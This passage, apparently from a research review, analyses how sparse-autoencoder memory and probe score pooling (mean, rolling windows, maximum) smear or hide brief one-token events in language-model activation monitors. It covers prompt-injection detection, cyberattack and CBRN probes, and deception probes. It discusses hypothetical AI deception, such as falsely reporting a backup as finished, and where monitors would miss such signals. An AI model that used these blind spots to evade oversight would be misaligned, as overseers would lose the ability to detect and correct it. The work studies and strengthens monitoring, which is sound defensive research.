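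The predictable code may be simpler than it looks from the number of active entries. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, Lubana and colleagues found that about 2,000 entries accounted for most of the predictable code, but these varied together in only 20 to 30 independent directions, compared with about 400 for the novel code. An analyst could study those 20 to 30 directions instead of thousands of entries, and could probably identify the topic or the speaker from them. A rare decision adds so little to the overall variation that it would probably fall outside them. The analyst could use a probe to search the whole code for it, but only if they already had labelled examples.

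## Persistent sparse autoencoders: a learned memory for each feature

Temporal SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis fix in advance which part of the tool handles lasting content. A persistent sparse autoencoder (persistent SAE) instead gives every feature its own memory and learns how long each memory should last. Each memory is a simple temporal filter, so we can calculate exactly how much it smears a brief event.

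### Activations and states

The encoder works as in a standard SAE, giving each feature an activation $a_t$, with about 20 features active per token. The decoder, however, reconstructs the hidden state from a second quantity, the feature's state $h_t$:

$$h_t = \lambda\, h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, a_t .$$

The persistence coefficient $\lambda$ is the share of the previous state that carries over to the next token. Each feature has its own coefficient, which can be from 0 to 0.999. With $\lambda = 0$, the state equals the activation, as in a standard SAE. The factor $1-\lambda$ keeps the state on the same scale as the activation, so if the activation stays at 1, the state approaches 1 for any $\lambda$.

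Luo and colleagues train the coefficients together with the rest of the network, on sequences of 256 tokens. Their loss has no term that rewards slowness, so a coefficient rises only if carrying the feature forward helps reconstruct later hidden states.

The sparsity limit applies to the activations but not to the states, which accumulate leftover values from earlier tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, about 560 states are above zero at any token. Most are tiny, and keeping only the 40 largest lowers the FVE from 0.725 to 0.718.

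### What the memory does to a brief event

Suppose that a feature has an activation of 1 at a single token and 0 everywhere else. Its state jumps to $1-\lambda$ at that token, then shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ at each later one. If the activation instead switches on and stays at 1, the state after $n$ tokens is $1-\lambda^n$. The table shows both cases for coefficients that Luo and colleagues report:

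| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Where it occurs | Peak after a one-token event | Tokens for a lasting state to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | One coefficient shared by all features, Pythia-160M | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.13 | Near the median feature, Pythia-160M | 0.87 | 2 |
| 0.44 | Slower than 95% of features, Pythia-160M | 0.56 | 3 |
| 0.918 | Slowest example listed for Gemma-2-2B | 0.08 | 27 |
| 0.999 | Upper limit | 0.001 | 2,302 |

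Smearing is therefore slight for most features but severe for the slowest ones, such as the Gemma cosmology feature with a coefficient of 0.918.

In the backup example, suppose a feature with this coefficient activates only at "fourth", with a value of 5. Its state peaks at 0.41, well below an alarm threshold of 1, and fades over the rest of the sentence. With a coefficient of 0.13, the state is 4.35 at "fourth" and 0.57 at "finished". If the activation instead stays at 5 until the end of the sentence, the slow feature's state crosses the threshold at "without" and reaches 2.9 by "originals". The crossing is two words late but still comes before the advice to delete the files.

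The end of a state is blurred in the same way. In the reasoning models that Yin and colleagues studied, a refusal signal dropped over the last few tokens before the answer. If a fully active refusal feature with a coefficient of 0.918 switched off, its state would still be 0.77 after three tokens. With a coefficient of 0.13, it would be 0.002.

The filter also makes brief events look slow. A rare one-token event has a delta value of 2, but the filter reduces this to $2(1-\lambda)$, the same as for an unfiltered state that lasts $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens. With a coefficient of $\lambda = 0.918$, sorting by delta value therefore can't distinguish a filtered one-token event from an unfiltered state that lasts about 12 tokens.

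The shape of the curve still gives some help. The state rises at the token where the event occurs and only then decays, so a faint peak is at least in the right place. The smearing is also reversible. Rearranging the equation gives

$$a_t = \frac{h_t - \lambda\, h_{t-1}}{1-\lambda},$$

so anyone who has the states and the coefficients can recover the activations exactly. In practice the tool already computes the activations, and the analyst only has to look at them.

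A one-token event in a slow feature would appear at 8% of its original height, among about 560 other states at the same token, so an analyst who reads only the largest states could easily overlook it.

### Why most memories are short

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of making features share coefficients. With a single coefficient for the whole dictionary on Pythia-160M, the learned value was about 0.04, which is almost no memory. With ten or more coefficients, the median stayed near 0.13. Giving every feature its own coefficient mainly added a tail of slower features, with the 95th percentile at 0.44, compared with 0.18 for 100 coefficients.

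Reconstruction error alone therefore penalizes making every feature slow. If a feature's direction is present in the hidden state at only one token, the memory adds a false tail at later tokens. The decoder can rescale the whole curve but can't remove the tail. Even with the best scaling, a fraction $\lambda^2$ of the feature's squared signal remains unexplained. That is under 2% for a coefficient of 0.13 and 84% for one of 0.918, so a feature that mostly marks brief events will tend to learn a short memory.

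Memory doesn't always help with lasting states either. If the encoder activates a feature at all 100 tokens of a 100-token state, a standard SAE can already reproduce it. A memory coefficient of 0.918 would add an error of about 11% from the slow rise and the leftover tail. Memory helps mainly when the encoder doesn't activate the feature at every token, for example because 20 other features have used up the sparsity budget. The memory can then fill the gaps without reducing sparsity.

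The gain available from memory seems small. Luo and colleagues gave standard SAEs a correction based on each feature's activation at the previous token. This removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the reconstruction error on Pythia-160M and about 0.4% on Gemma-2-2B. Activations from unrelated text gave no improvement, so the gain came from context.

Measurements of standard SAEs also show that most features are active only briefly. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) counted how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active for in five language models. In Gemma-2-2B, the average run grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper layers. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, the averages stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the growth with depth depended on token order.

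A feature that is active on 5% of tokens, in runs averaging 1.8 tokens, has a delta value of about 1.2, which is closer to the value for white noise than to that for a lasting state. A few features were much slower, with runs averaging tens of tokens, but fewer than 1% of the features in any layer had runs averaging more than 25 tokens.

Some of the short runs are probably artefacts, because a feature close to the activation threshold can drop out for a token without any real change in the model. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that for a typical feature, 5% to 11% of runs were followed by exactly one inactive token and then another run. Ignoring these one-token gaps lengthened the average run in a layer by 10% to 44%. A persistent SAE with a coefficient of 0.5 smooths over such gaps by keeping half of the state through each one.

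Cagnetta and Acevedo measured only the 1,000 most active features in each layer, because rarer ones had too few runs for a stable average. A feature for a sudden decision to deceive would almost certainly be too rare to include.

Rare features pose a problem for persistent SAEs too. Luo and colleagues start every coefficient at about 0.5 and adjust it during training. They show that the starting value barely affects the overall distribution of coefficients, but the coefficient of a rarely active feature gets few updates. It could therefore stay near 0.5, which would halve the peak of a one-token event and would be weak evidence of how long such events last. When Luo and colleagues later fitted coefficients to a standard SAE, they set the coefficient close to zero for features that never activated.

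A feature's coefficient is also learned from every context in which the feature is active. A deception feature might learn a long memory from novels and news stories in which someone lies for pages. The coefficient is fixed after training, so if the same feature marked a one-token decision in a backup report, the state would spread that signal over later tokens.

### Two readings of the same feature

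An analyst can read either the state or the activation, and for slow features the two look completely different. Luo and colleagues compared them using the smoothness score of Bhalla and colleagues, which is based on each feature's largest jump. They counted the 1% of features with the highest coefficients as slow and the 50% with the lowest as fast. Lower scores are smoother:

| Features | Reading | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
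|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | State | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Slow | Activation | 0.206 | 0.263 |
| Fast | State | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| Fast | Activation | 0.215 | 0.202 |

The activations of slow features are rougher than those of a standard SAE, which scores about 0.15, so the filter, not the encoder, makes the states of slow features smooth. The filter multiplies each activation by $1-\lambda$. To reach a given state in a single step, a feature with a coefficient of 0.918 therefore needs an activation about 12 times as large as that state. This may partly explain why slow features activate in large bursts.

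These bursts tend to occur at particular tokens. Slow features are active disproportionately often at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast features at nouns. Luo and colleagues point to other research suggesting that language models use structural tokens to gather information from the surrounding text. Decisions to refuse also form at template tokens, and Lindsey and colleagues found plans for rhymes at line breaks. An analyst searching for a sudden decision should therefore check the activations of slow features as well as fast ones.

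The states track a topic better than the activations do. Luo and colleagues joined sentences from four exam subjects and compared the slow features at every pair of tokens, on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. With the states, pairs from the same subject were on average 0.57 more similar than pairs from different subjects. The gap was 0.03 with the activations of the same features and 0.14 with the high-level group of a temporal SAE.

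Anyone who read only the activations could therefore mistake a lasting state for a series of unrelated bursts. If a deceptive state lasted for a paragraph, the encoder might activate its feature only at a few commas and full stops, and the memory would sustain the feature's value between them. But a continuous value in memory doesn't prove that the language model's activity was continuous, since one burst is enough to produce a long tail.

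Reading only the slow features would leave out most brief events. On either model, the slowest 1% is 164 of 16,384 features. Luo and colleagues' slow examples are broad subjects such as population-based cancer research, ethnic conflict and microbial life in alpine soils. Their fast examples include the word "In" at the start of a sentence and the phrase "all of". A feature for a momentary decision would more likely be fast, like these, even if its meaning were far more important.

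Slow features are also somewhat harder to interpret from individual activations. On Gemma-2-2B, automatic explanations scored 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones. A slow feature's bursts often fall on a comma or a conjunction, and a reader can infer little about the topic from that token alone.

### Adding a running average to a standard SAE

Luo and colleagues also ran the simplest experiment on smearing. They took a trained standard SAE for Gemma-2-2B, kept its encoder fixed, and applied the same filter to all its features. They then raised the coefficient and measured what was lost and gained. To measure the gain, they joined passages from different exam subjects and trained a probe to identify the subject at each token. The probe's score is an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

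| Filter on the standard SAE | FVE, original decoder | FVE, retrained decoder | Topic detection, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | – | 0.79 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| $\lambda = 0.99$ | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

At a coefficient of 0.9, the topic probe scored highest, but the dictionary had lost most of its ability to reproduce the hidden states. Retraining the decoder restored only a little of that ability. A researcher who judged the tool by how well it tracked topics would conclude that heavy averaging had improved it. At 0.99, the topic score fell too, probably because the state still contained the previous subject after the text had changed to a new one.

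This is the clearest measurement of how much variation a filter loses in a language-model dictionary. The lost variation covers everything that changes quickly, most of it ordinary words, and the measurement does not show how many safety-relevant events were lost. The low FVE also overstates the loss in one respect, because the decoder received only the current state. If it had also received the previous state, it could have undone the filter completely.

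Luo and colleagues then let each feature of the standard SAE learn its own coefficient, again with the encoder fixed. The FVE returned to 0.73, but topic detection with all features was only 0.81. The slowest 1% of features scored 0.56, compared with 0.80 for the slowest 1% of a true persistent SAE. A memory added afterwards can only extend features that the encoder learned for single tokens. Training the encoder and memory together produced different features, a small group of which contained most of the information about the topic.

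Using all its features, the persistent SAE scored 0.83, lower than the standard SAE with a uniform coefficient of 0.9. Its advantage is that it concentrates the topic in a few features without sacrificing reconstruction.

The turn-averaged dictionary of Der and colleagues is a more extreme case, because it learns from an average that weights every token in a turn equally. When they used it to reconstruct the hidden states of individual tokens, its error was 1.80, compared with 0.16 for a standard SAE, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than outputting zeros. Unlike the filter in a persistent SAE, this average can't be undone, since many different sequences of hidden states have the same mean.

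Der and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the detail. One trains a second dictionary on the difference between each token's hidden state and the average for the turn. A one-token event of height 5 in a 50-token turn would add 0.1 to the average, but the difference would contain a spike of 4.9. The two dictionaries had a combined error of 0.21. The other way is to train a single dictionary, with half of its features also trained to reconstruct the average. Its error was 0.17, close to that of the standard SAE.

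Although this second dictionary reconstructed individual tokens well, about 99% of the 128 top-ranked features for a turn came from the half trained on averages. Features from the other half rarely made the list, so anyone who read only the list could miss a brief event that the dictionary had represented accurately.

### Detecting prompt injections after the fact

Luo and colleagues tested persistent SAEs on one safety problem, detecting prompt injections. An agent that reads an injection in an email might continue its task for hundreds of tokens before acting on it, and a monitor that reacts only to the injected text could have lost the signal by then.

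The data came from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents use simulated tools. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had carried out banking, travel and office tasks, some of which exposed it to an injection. Luo and colleagues kept only the failed attacks, in which the agent did not do what the attacker wanted. A successful attack usually ends in something obvious, such as a money transfer, which a monitor could flag without detecting the injection. Tasks without an injection served as the comparison.

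Luo and colleagues then ran Gemma-2-2B on a transcript of each task and used the dictionaries to encode its hidden states at layer 12. For each kind of dictionary, they trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text, which either contained an injection or was harmless. They tested each probe, without retraining it, at points up to 350 tokens later.

The fast features and the standard SAEs gave the best detection at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy fell towards chance as the distance from that point grew. The slow features were less accurate at first but kept a clearer signal at longer distances.

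The memory alone can't explain all of this. With a coefficient of 0.918, only 1.4% of a state remains after 50 tokens, and almost nothing after 350. To keep a tenth of its state for 350 tokens, a feature would need a coefficient above 0.993. The five slow Gemma features that Luo and colleagues list have coefficients between 0.77 and 0.92. Unless the signal came from a few much slower features, later hidden states must have activated the same features again. Luo and colleagues also suggest that carried-over state and renewed activation both contribute.

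Renewed activation would mean that Gemma still represented something related to the injection long after reading it, which is good for monitoring. But the feature could be responding to new clues in the later text. An agent that resists an attack may comment on the strange instruction, or begin to follow it and stop, and selecting only failed attacks doesn't exclude these cases.

The fixed probe also favours slow features. If information about the injection moves from one set of features to another, a probe trained at the start will fail even though the information is still there. The states of slow features change little from token to token, so a fixed probe is more likely to keep working on them. Retraining the probes at each distance would show whether the standard SAEs had lost the signal or only represented it differently.

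Luo and colleagues then tested whether the directions the probes used affected Gemma's own judgement. They cut each transcript at various distances after the untrusted text and asked Gemma whether it should be flagged for prompt injection. For each dictionary, they took the 128 features with the largest weights in the probe and combined their directions into one. They scaled this direction to 10% of the hidden state's size, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state at the last token of the question. They measured the effect as half the difference in Gemma's preference for "yes" over "no" between adding and subtracting the direction.

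At every distance, the direction from the slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect. Directions from the standard SAEs had small effects or pushed the answer the wrong way. So adding the slow direction changes Gemma's answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the answer depended on that direction beforehand. Testing that would require removing the signal and seeing whether Gemma's judgement got worse.

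As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, Gemma was an outside reader, so none of this shows that a persistent state influenced the agent's actions. The intervention also changed Gemma's hidden state directly. It did not change the dictionary's memory, which is part of the analyst's tool and has no effect on the language model.

Slow features can detect an injection more easily than a one-token decision, because an injection usually runs over several tokens, stays in the context, and can affect how the model reads everything after it. The decision to write "finished" in the backup report might leave no such trace. A slow feature would then peak faintly at "fourth", and nothing would activate it again. Even for injections, the slow features were the weaker detectors at the moment closest to the event, so a monitor would do better to use both groups.

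### Longer memories in larger models

Luo and colleagues trained persistent SAEs on ten language models and found that larger models tended to have higher coefficients. Across the seven Pythia models, the median coefficient rose from 0.125 in the smallest (160 million parameters) to 0.338 in the largest (12 billion), and the 95th percentile rose from 0.445 to 0.622. The rank correlation between model size and median coefficient was 0.89 within the Pythia family and 0.93 across all ten models, where 1 would mean that every larger model had a higher median.

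For the median feature, this lowers the peak of a one-token event from 0.88 to 0.66 of its original height. In the slowest 5% of features in the largest Pythia model, the peak would be at most 0.38. If the trend continues beyond 12 billion parameters, reading only the states would hide more in larger models, which matter most for safety.

Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models can track more of the distant context and so devote more features to it, but they did not test this. The experimental design could also contribute, because every dictionary had 16,384 features and about 20 activations per token regardless of model size. A larger model's hidden states probably contain more to describe, so a dictionary with the same limits would miss more information that memory could supply. Repeating the comparison with both numbers increasing with model size would help separate the two explanations.

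The comparison between models is also limited to one layer from each. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that features stayed active for longer in deeper layers in all five of their models, with most of the increase in the first half of the network. A difference between two models could therefore partly reflect how deep the chosen layers were.

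## Activation monitors that average scores over tokens

Google DeepMind and Anthropic use probes to check their models' hidden states for signs of misuse. A probe gives every token a score, and the monitor combines these scores into one number and compares it with a threshold. If the monitor averages the scores over tokens, it imposes slowness after the probe has read the hidden states, and no dictionary is involved. Researchers have measured the missed attacks and false alarms that this averaging causes. Nobody appears to have made the same measurements for slow dictionaries.

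### Ways to pool the scores

A linear probe scores token $t$ as $z_t = u^\top x_t + b$, where $u$ and $b$ are learned. For a text of $T$ tokens, the main ways to pool the scores are:

| Pooling | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ |
| Rolling mean over $w$ tokens, then maximum | $\max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} z_{t-k}$ |
| Exponential average, then maximum | $\max_t e_t$, where $e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$ |
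| Attention-weighted mean | $\sum_t q_t z_t$, where $q_t = e^{m_t} / \sum_s e^{m_s}$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ |

The exponential average is the same filter as the memory in a persistent SAE, with $\lambda = 1-\alpha$. In the attention-weighted mean, $m_t$ is a second learned score that determines how much token $t$ counts. Softmax pooling is a simpler version that uses the probe score in place of $m_t$, so high-scoring tokens count more.

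Suppose that a probe gives a score of 5 during an event and 0 at all other tokens. With a ten-token window, $\alpha = 0.5$ and plain softmax weights, the pooled scores are:

| Pooling | 1 token in 100 | 10 tokens in 100 | 1 token in 10,000 | 10 tokens in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Rolling mean | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Exponential average | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
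| Softmax | 3.0 | 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Of these scores, only the maximum is unaffected by the length of the event or the text. The mean and softmax scores depend on the fraction of the text the event occupies, so even a ten-token event barely changes them in a long text. The rolling mean and exponential average depend on how many tokens the event lasts, regardless of the text's length.

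### Matching the window to the event

Real probe scores are noisy, which is the main reason to average them. Suppose that an event raises the score by $s$ for $L$ tokens, and that the noise at each token is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging over $w$ tokens reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$. It leaves the signal at $s$ if the event fills the window, and otherwise reduces it to $sL/w$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

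$$\frac{s}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\min(L, w)}{\sqrt{w}} .$$

For a one-token event, the ratio falls by a factor of $\sqrt{w}$. For an event at least as long as the window, it rises by the same factor. The ratio is highest when $w = L$. Relative to no averaging, it is:

| Length of event | 4-token window | 16-token window | 64-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 16 tokens | 2 | 4 | 2 |
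| 100 tokens | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Averaging over a 16-token window shrinks a one-token spike of four standard deviations to one, which is indistinguishable from noise. The same averaging raises a state that lasts all 16 tokens from one standard deviation above the background to four, which is easy to detect.

Averaging is less useful when the noise persists across tokens. If the noise on neighbouring tokens has a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further token, a 16-token window reduces the noise by a factor of 2.4 instead of the 4 it would achieve with independent noise. A one-token signal still shrinks by a factor of 16. Averaging doesn't reduce noise that lasts for the whole text, such as a constant response to its topic.

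### What the maximum costs

The maximum preserves a one-token event, but every token is another chance for a false alarm. If a harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability 1 in 10,000, the probability that a harmless 1,000-token text triggers the alarm is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\% .$$

At 900,000 tokens, a false alarm is practically certain. To limit false alarms to 1% of texts, the rate per token would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for the shorter text and 1 in 90 million for the longer one.

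If the noise follows a bell curve, the threshold only has to rise from 4.3 standard deviations to 5.6 for a text 900 times as long, so a brief event has to be about a third stronger to be detected. A one-token spike would have to reach about 17 standard deviations to trigger a monitor that averages scores over a 16-token window, with the same 1% false-alarm rate on 1,000-token texts.

However, individual words can cause much larger spikes than a bell curve would predict. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that classified a message about someone using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the word "emergency" was removed. This probe used attention weights, so spikes aren't only a problem for monitors that take the maximum score, although they affect the maximum most.

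### Properties of a whole conversation

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those involving medical or financial advice. They used about 8,000 synthetic texts of roughly 20 to 200 words for training, and tested the probes on six other datasets with texts of up to 4,000 tokens.

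Attention weighting, softmax and the plain mean worked best, with only small differences between them. The probe with attention weighting had an average AUROC of about 0.92. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, it caught 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language-model classifier caught 55%. Reading only the last token worked poorly throughout. The maximum and a 40-token rolling mean came close to the best methods on only one dataset, which had 86 medical dialogues.

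McKenzie and colleagues suggest that averaging worked because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, though in the medical dialogues a few specific words may have been enough to determine them. The target was therefore usually a property of the whole text, and by the arithmetic above, a long window is better for detecting such properties. The results don't show which method would best detect a one-token decision.

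### A harmful request in a very long prompt

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied a target that occupies much less of the text. They trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, with attacks of under 10,000 tokens. Some test prompts combined a harmful request with a very large amount of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

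| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Exponential average ($\alpha = 0.5$), then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum, 10 heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention-weighted mean over 10 tokens, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

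In the two rows for the maximum, the probe computes several scores for each token, one per head. It then takes each head's highest score across the tokens and adds these together.

The pooling method had little effect on the detection of short attacks but a very large effect on the detection of long ones. Mean pooling missed nearly all of the long attacks because the request was a small part of the text. Attention weighting should be able to pick out a short passage, but the probe had learned its weights on short prompts. Weights that concentrate on the right tokens among a few thousand may be too weak to do that among a million.

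Taking the maximum score instead caused false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues set every threshold using only short prompts, and longer prompts contain many more harmless tokens that could exceed the threshold. A higher threshold for long prompts would have reduced these false alarms but would also have missed more attacks.

For further experiments they selected the probe in the last row, which takes a weighted average over each ten-token window and then the maximum across windows. The weights are learned, so the probe can give most of the weight in a window to one token. A one-token spike therefore does not have to shrink to a tenth of its height, as it would in a plain rolling mean.

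Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe this way and then dropped the averaging at test time, which gives the most direct measure of what smoothing does. Without averaging, the probe missed 1.7% of long attacks instead of 3.0%, but its false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 1.8%. These differences are tiny. The rise in false alarms amounts to five of the 812 harmless prompts, and the attack percentages fit a test set of 231, which would mean three fewer missed attacks. The overall error was slightly lower without averaging, but they kept the averaging because the results without it were much more uncertain.

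An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks and raising false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. When the training and test texts were of the same kind, the choice of pooling method again made little difference. On ordinary text-classification tasks, attention weighting and taking the maximum had median AUROCs within 0.01 of each other.

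These experiments come closest to testing a brief event, since the harmful request is a tiny fraction of the prompt. But even a short request usually lasts longer than the ten-token window, and the model may continue to represent it afterwards. The probes also process only the user's input, so the experiments didn't test detection of a decision that the model makes while writing its answer.

### Why Anthropic kept the smoothing

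In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that monitors Anthropic's models as they write, to stop them from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One flag blocks the rest of an answer, so an isolated false spike could cut off a harmless one. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens during training, assuming that harmful content produces consistent evidence. In use, the monitor takes an exponential average instead, because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

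They tested this choice on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to obtain such information, cutting each off at 20,000 tokens. They set the threshold so the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. With smoothing and a loss that gives high-scoring tokens more weight, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Removing either one made the probe worse, and removing both made it worse still.

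The weighted loss helps the probe detect states that begin abruptly. Each training label applies to a whole conversation, but an answer may be harmless for several paragraphs before it becomes harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe to give the harmless opening high scores too. The weighted loss mostly ignores tokens with low scores, so the probe can give the opening low scores and raise them when the content changes. The smoothing then delays this rise by a few tokens.

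The probe performed best with a window of around 16 tokens, and worse with no smoothing or a much longer window. Detailed harmful answers are usually much longer than 16 tokens, so by the simple formula, a longer window should work better. Persistent noise could explain the difference, since it limits the gain from a longer window. The evidence may also come in bursts, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that the harm signal in answers is stronger at some tokens than at others. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that too much averaging makes the probe perform worse even when the target is long-lasting.

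In the production system, the probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. The final score for those conversations is a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. During a month-long trial, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. A first stage that can tolerate a hundred times as many false alarms needs less smoothing. On 1,000-token texts with normally distributed noise, the maximum token score would need a threshold of 4.9 standard deviations for a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, but only 3.9 for 5.5%.

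This helps less if the second classifier can't confirm the event, because its score makes up almost half of the final score. That classifier reads the conversation, not the hidden states. In the backup example, it could in principle compare the answer with the log. It would have much less evidence if a model briefly recognised that it was being tested and never mentioned it.

### When more smoothing stops helping

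He, Sel and colleagues (2026) smooth scores further in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They attribute many false alarms to technical terms that appear in both harmful and harmless discussions. Their method keeps the 16-token window but averages the eight highest-scoring windows in a text instead of focusing on one, and it penalises variation among the high-scoring windows.

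Using eight windows does not further weaken the signal from a one-token event, because the windows overlap and a single spike raises 16 of them by the same amount. In use, the method also applies an exponential average with $\alpha = 0.1$ to the window scores. Together, the two filters reduce a one-token spike to about 5% of its height and delay its peak by 15 tokens.

He and colleagues compared pooling methods using a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. A perfect score is 100%, and chance is about 2%. With Gemma-2-9B, the plain mean scored over 95% at distinguishing harmful biology conversations from ordinary chats, but 26% when the harmless conversations were also about biology. Their own method scored 95% on the first test and 74% on the second, and softmax pooling scored 73% on the second.

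The monitor that averaged scores had probably learned to detect the topic. This resembles the failure on video with fixed backgrounds, where a network represented the background and ignored the moving dot. Averaging removes brief noise, but it favours any harmless property that lasts as long as the target. He et al. acknowledge that long technical conversations remain a problem even for their method.

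They also varied which texts the penalty on variation applied to. This is a rare comparison with and without a smoothness term, although in a probe and not in a dictionary. The scores on conversations about chemical weapons, using the eight-window method, were:

| Model | No penalty | Penalty on harmless texts | Penalty on all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 81.7% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 76.2% | 74.7% |
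| Gemma-2-9B | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.0% |

He and colleagues repeated this with two other pooling methods. Extending the penalty from harmless texts to all texts lowered the score in all nine comparisons, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. They explain that harmful conversations can contain several separate pieces of evidence, which the penalty suppresses.

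A dictionary trained without labels can't apply its slowness term only to harmless text, so it may suppress some useful signals along with the noise. These conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, and the target was harmful intent sustained across them. The experiment therefore shows that a smoothness penalty can weaken uneven evidence of a lasting property, but it doesn't measure how much the penalty would weaken a one-token event.

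### Pooling in deception monitors

The choice of pooling matters more for deception, because nobody knows how long its signal lasts. The 2025 deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged their scores over tokens, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* adopts this as one of its pooling methods. In a 200-token response with independent noise, averaging lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of a one-token event by a factor of 14. These probes could therefore detect sustained deception but miss a lie whose signal appears at only one token.

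Replacing the mean with the maximum may not solve this. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), using the highest token score was worse than using the last token's score in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. The probe's direction came only from last tokens, so it may have been unsuited to scoring other tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) instead took the maximum of each activation across a text before classifying the text. This worked best for detecting social and governance topics, while the last token worked best for environmental ones. A monitor that uses the maximum probably needs a probe trained for that purpose.

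A monitor could also use windows of 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens at the same time and raise an alarm if any of them exceeded its own threshold. With normally distributed noise, keeping the total false-alarm rate at 1% for 1,000-token texts would raise each threshold from 4.3 to about 4.6 standard deviations. An event would then have to be only 7% stronger to trigger an alarm than with a single window of the right length. Individual words can cause spikes in the scores, so the one-token window would need a higher threshold than this, set using real harmless text.
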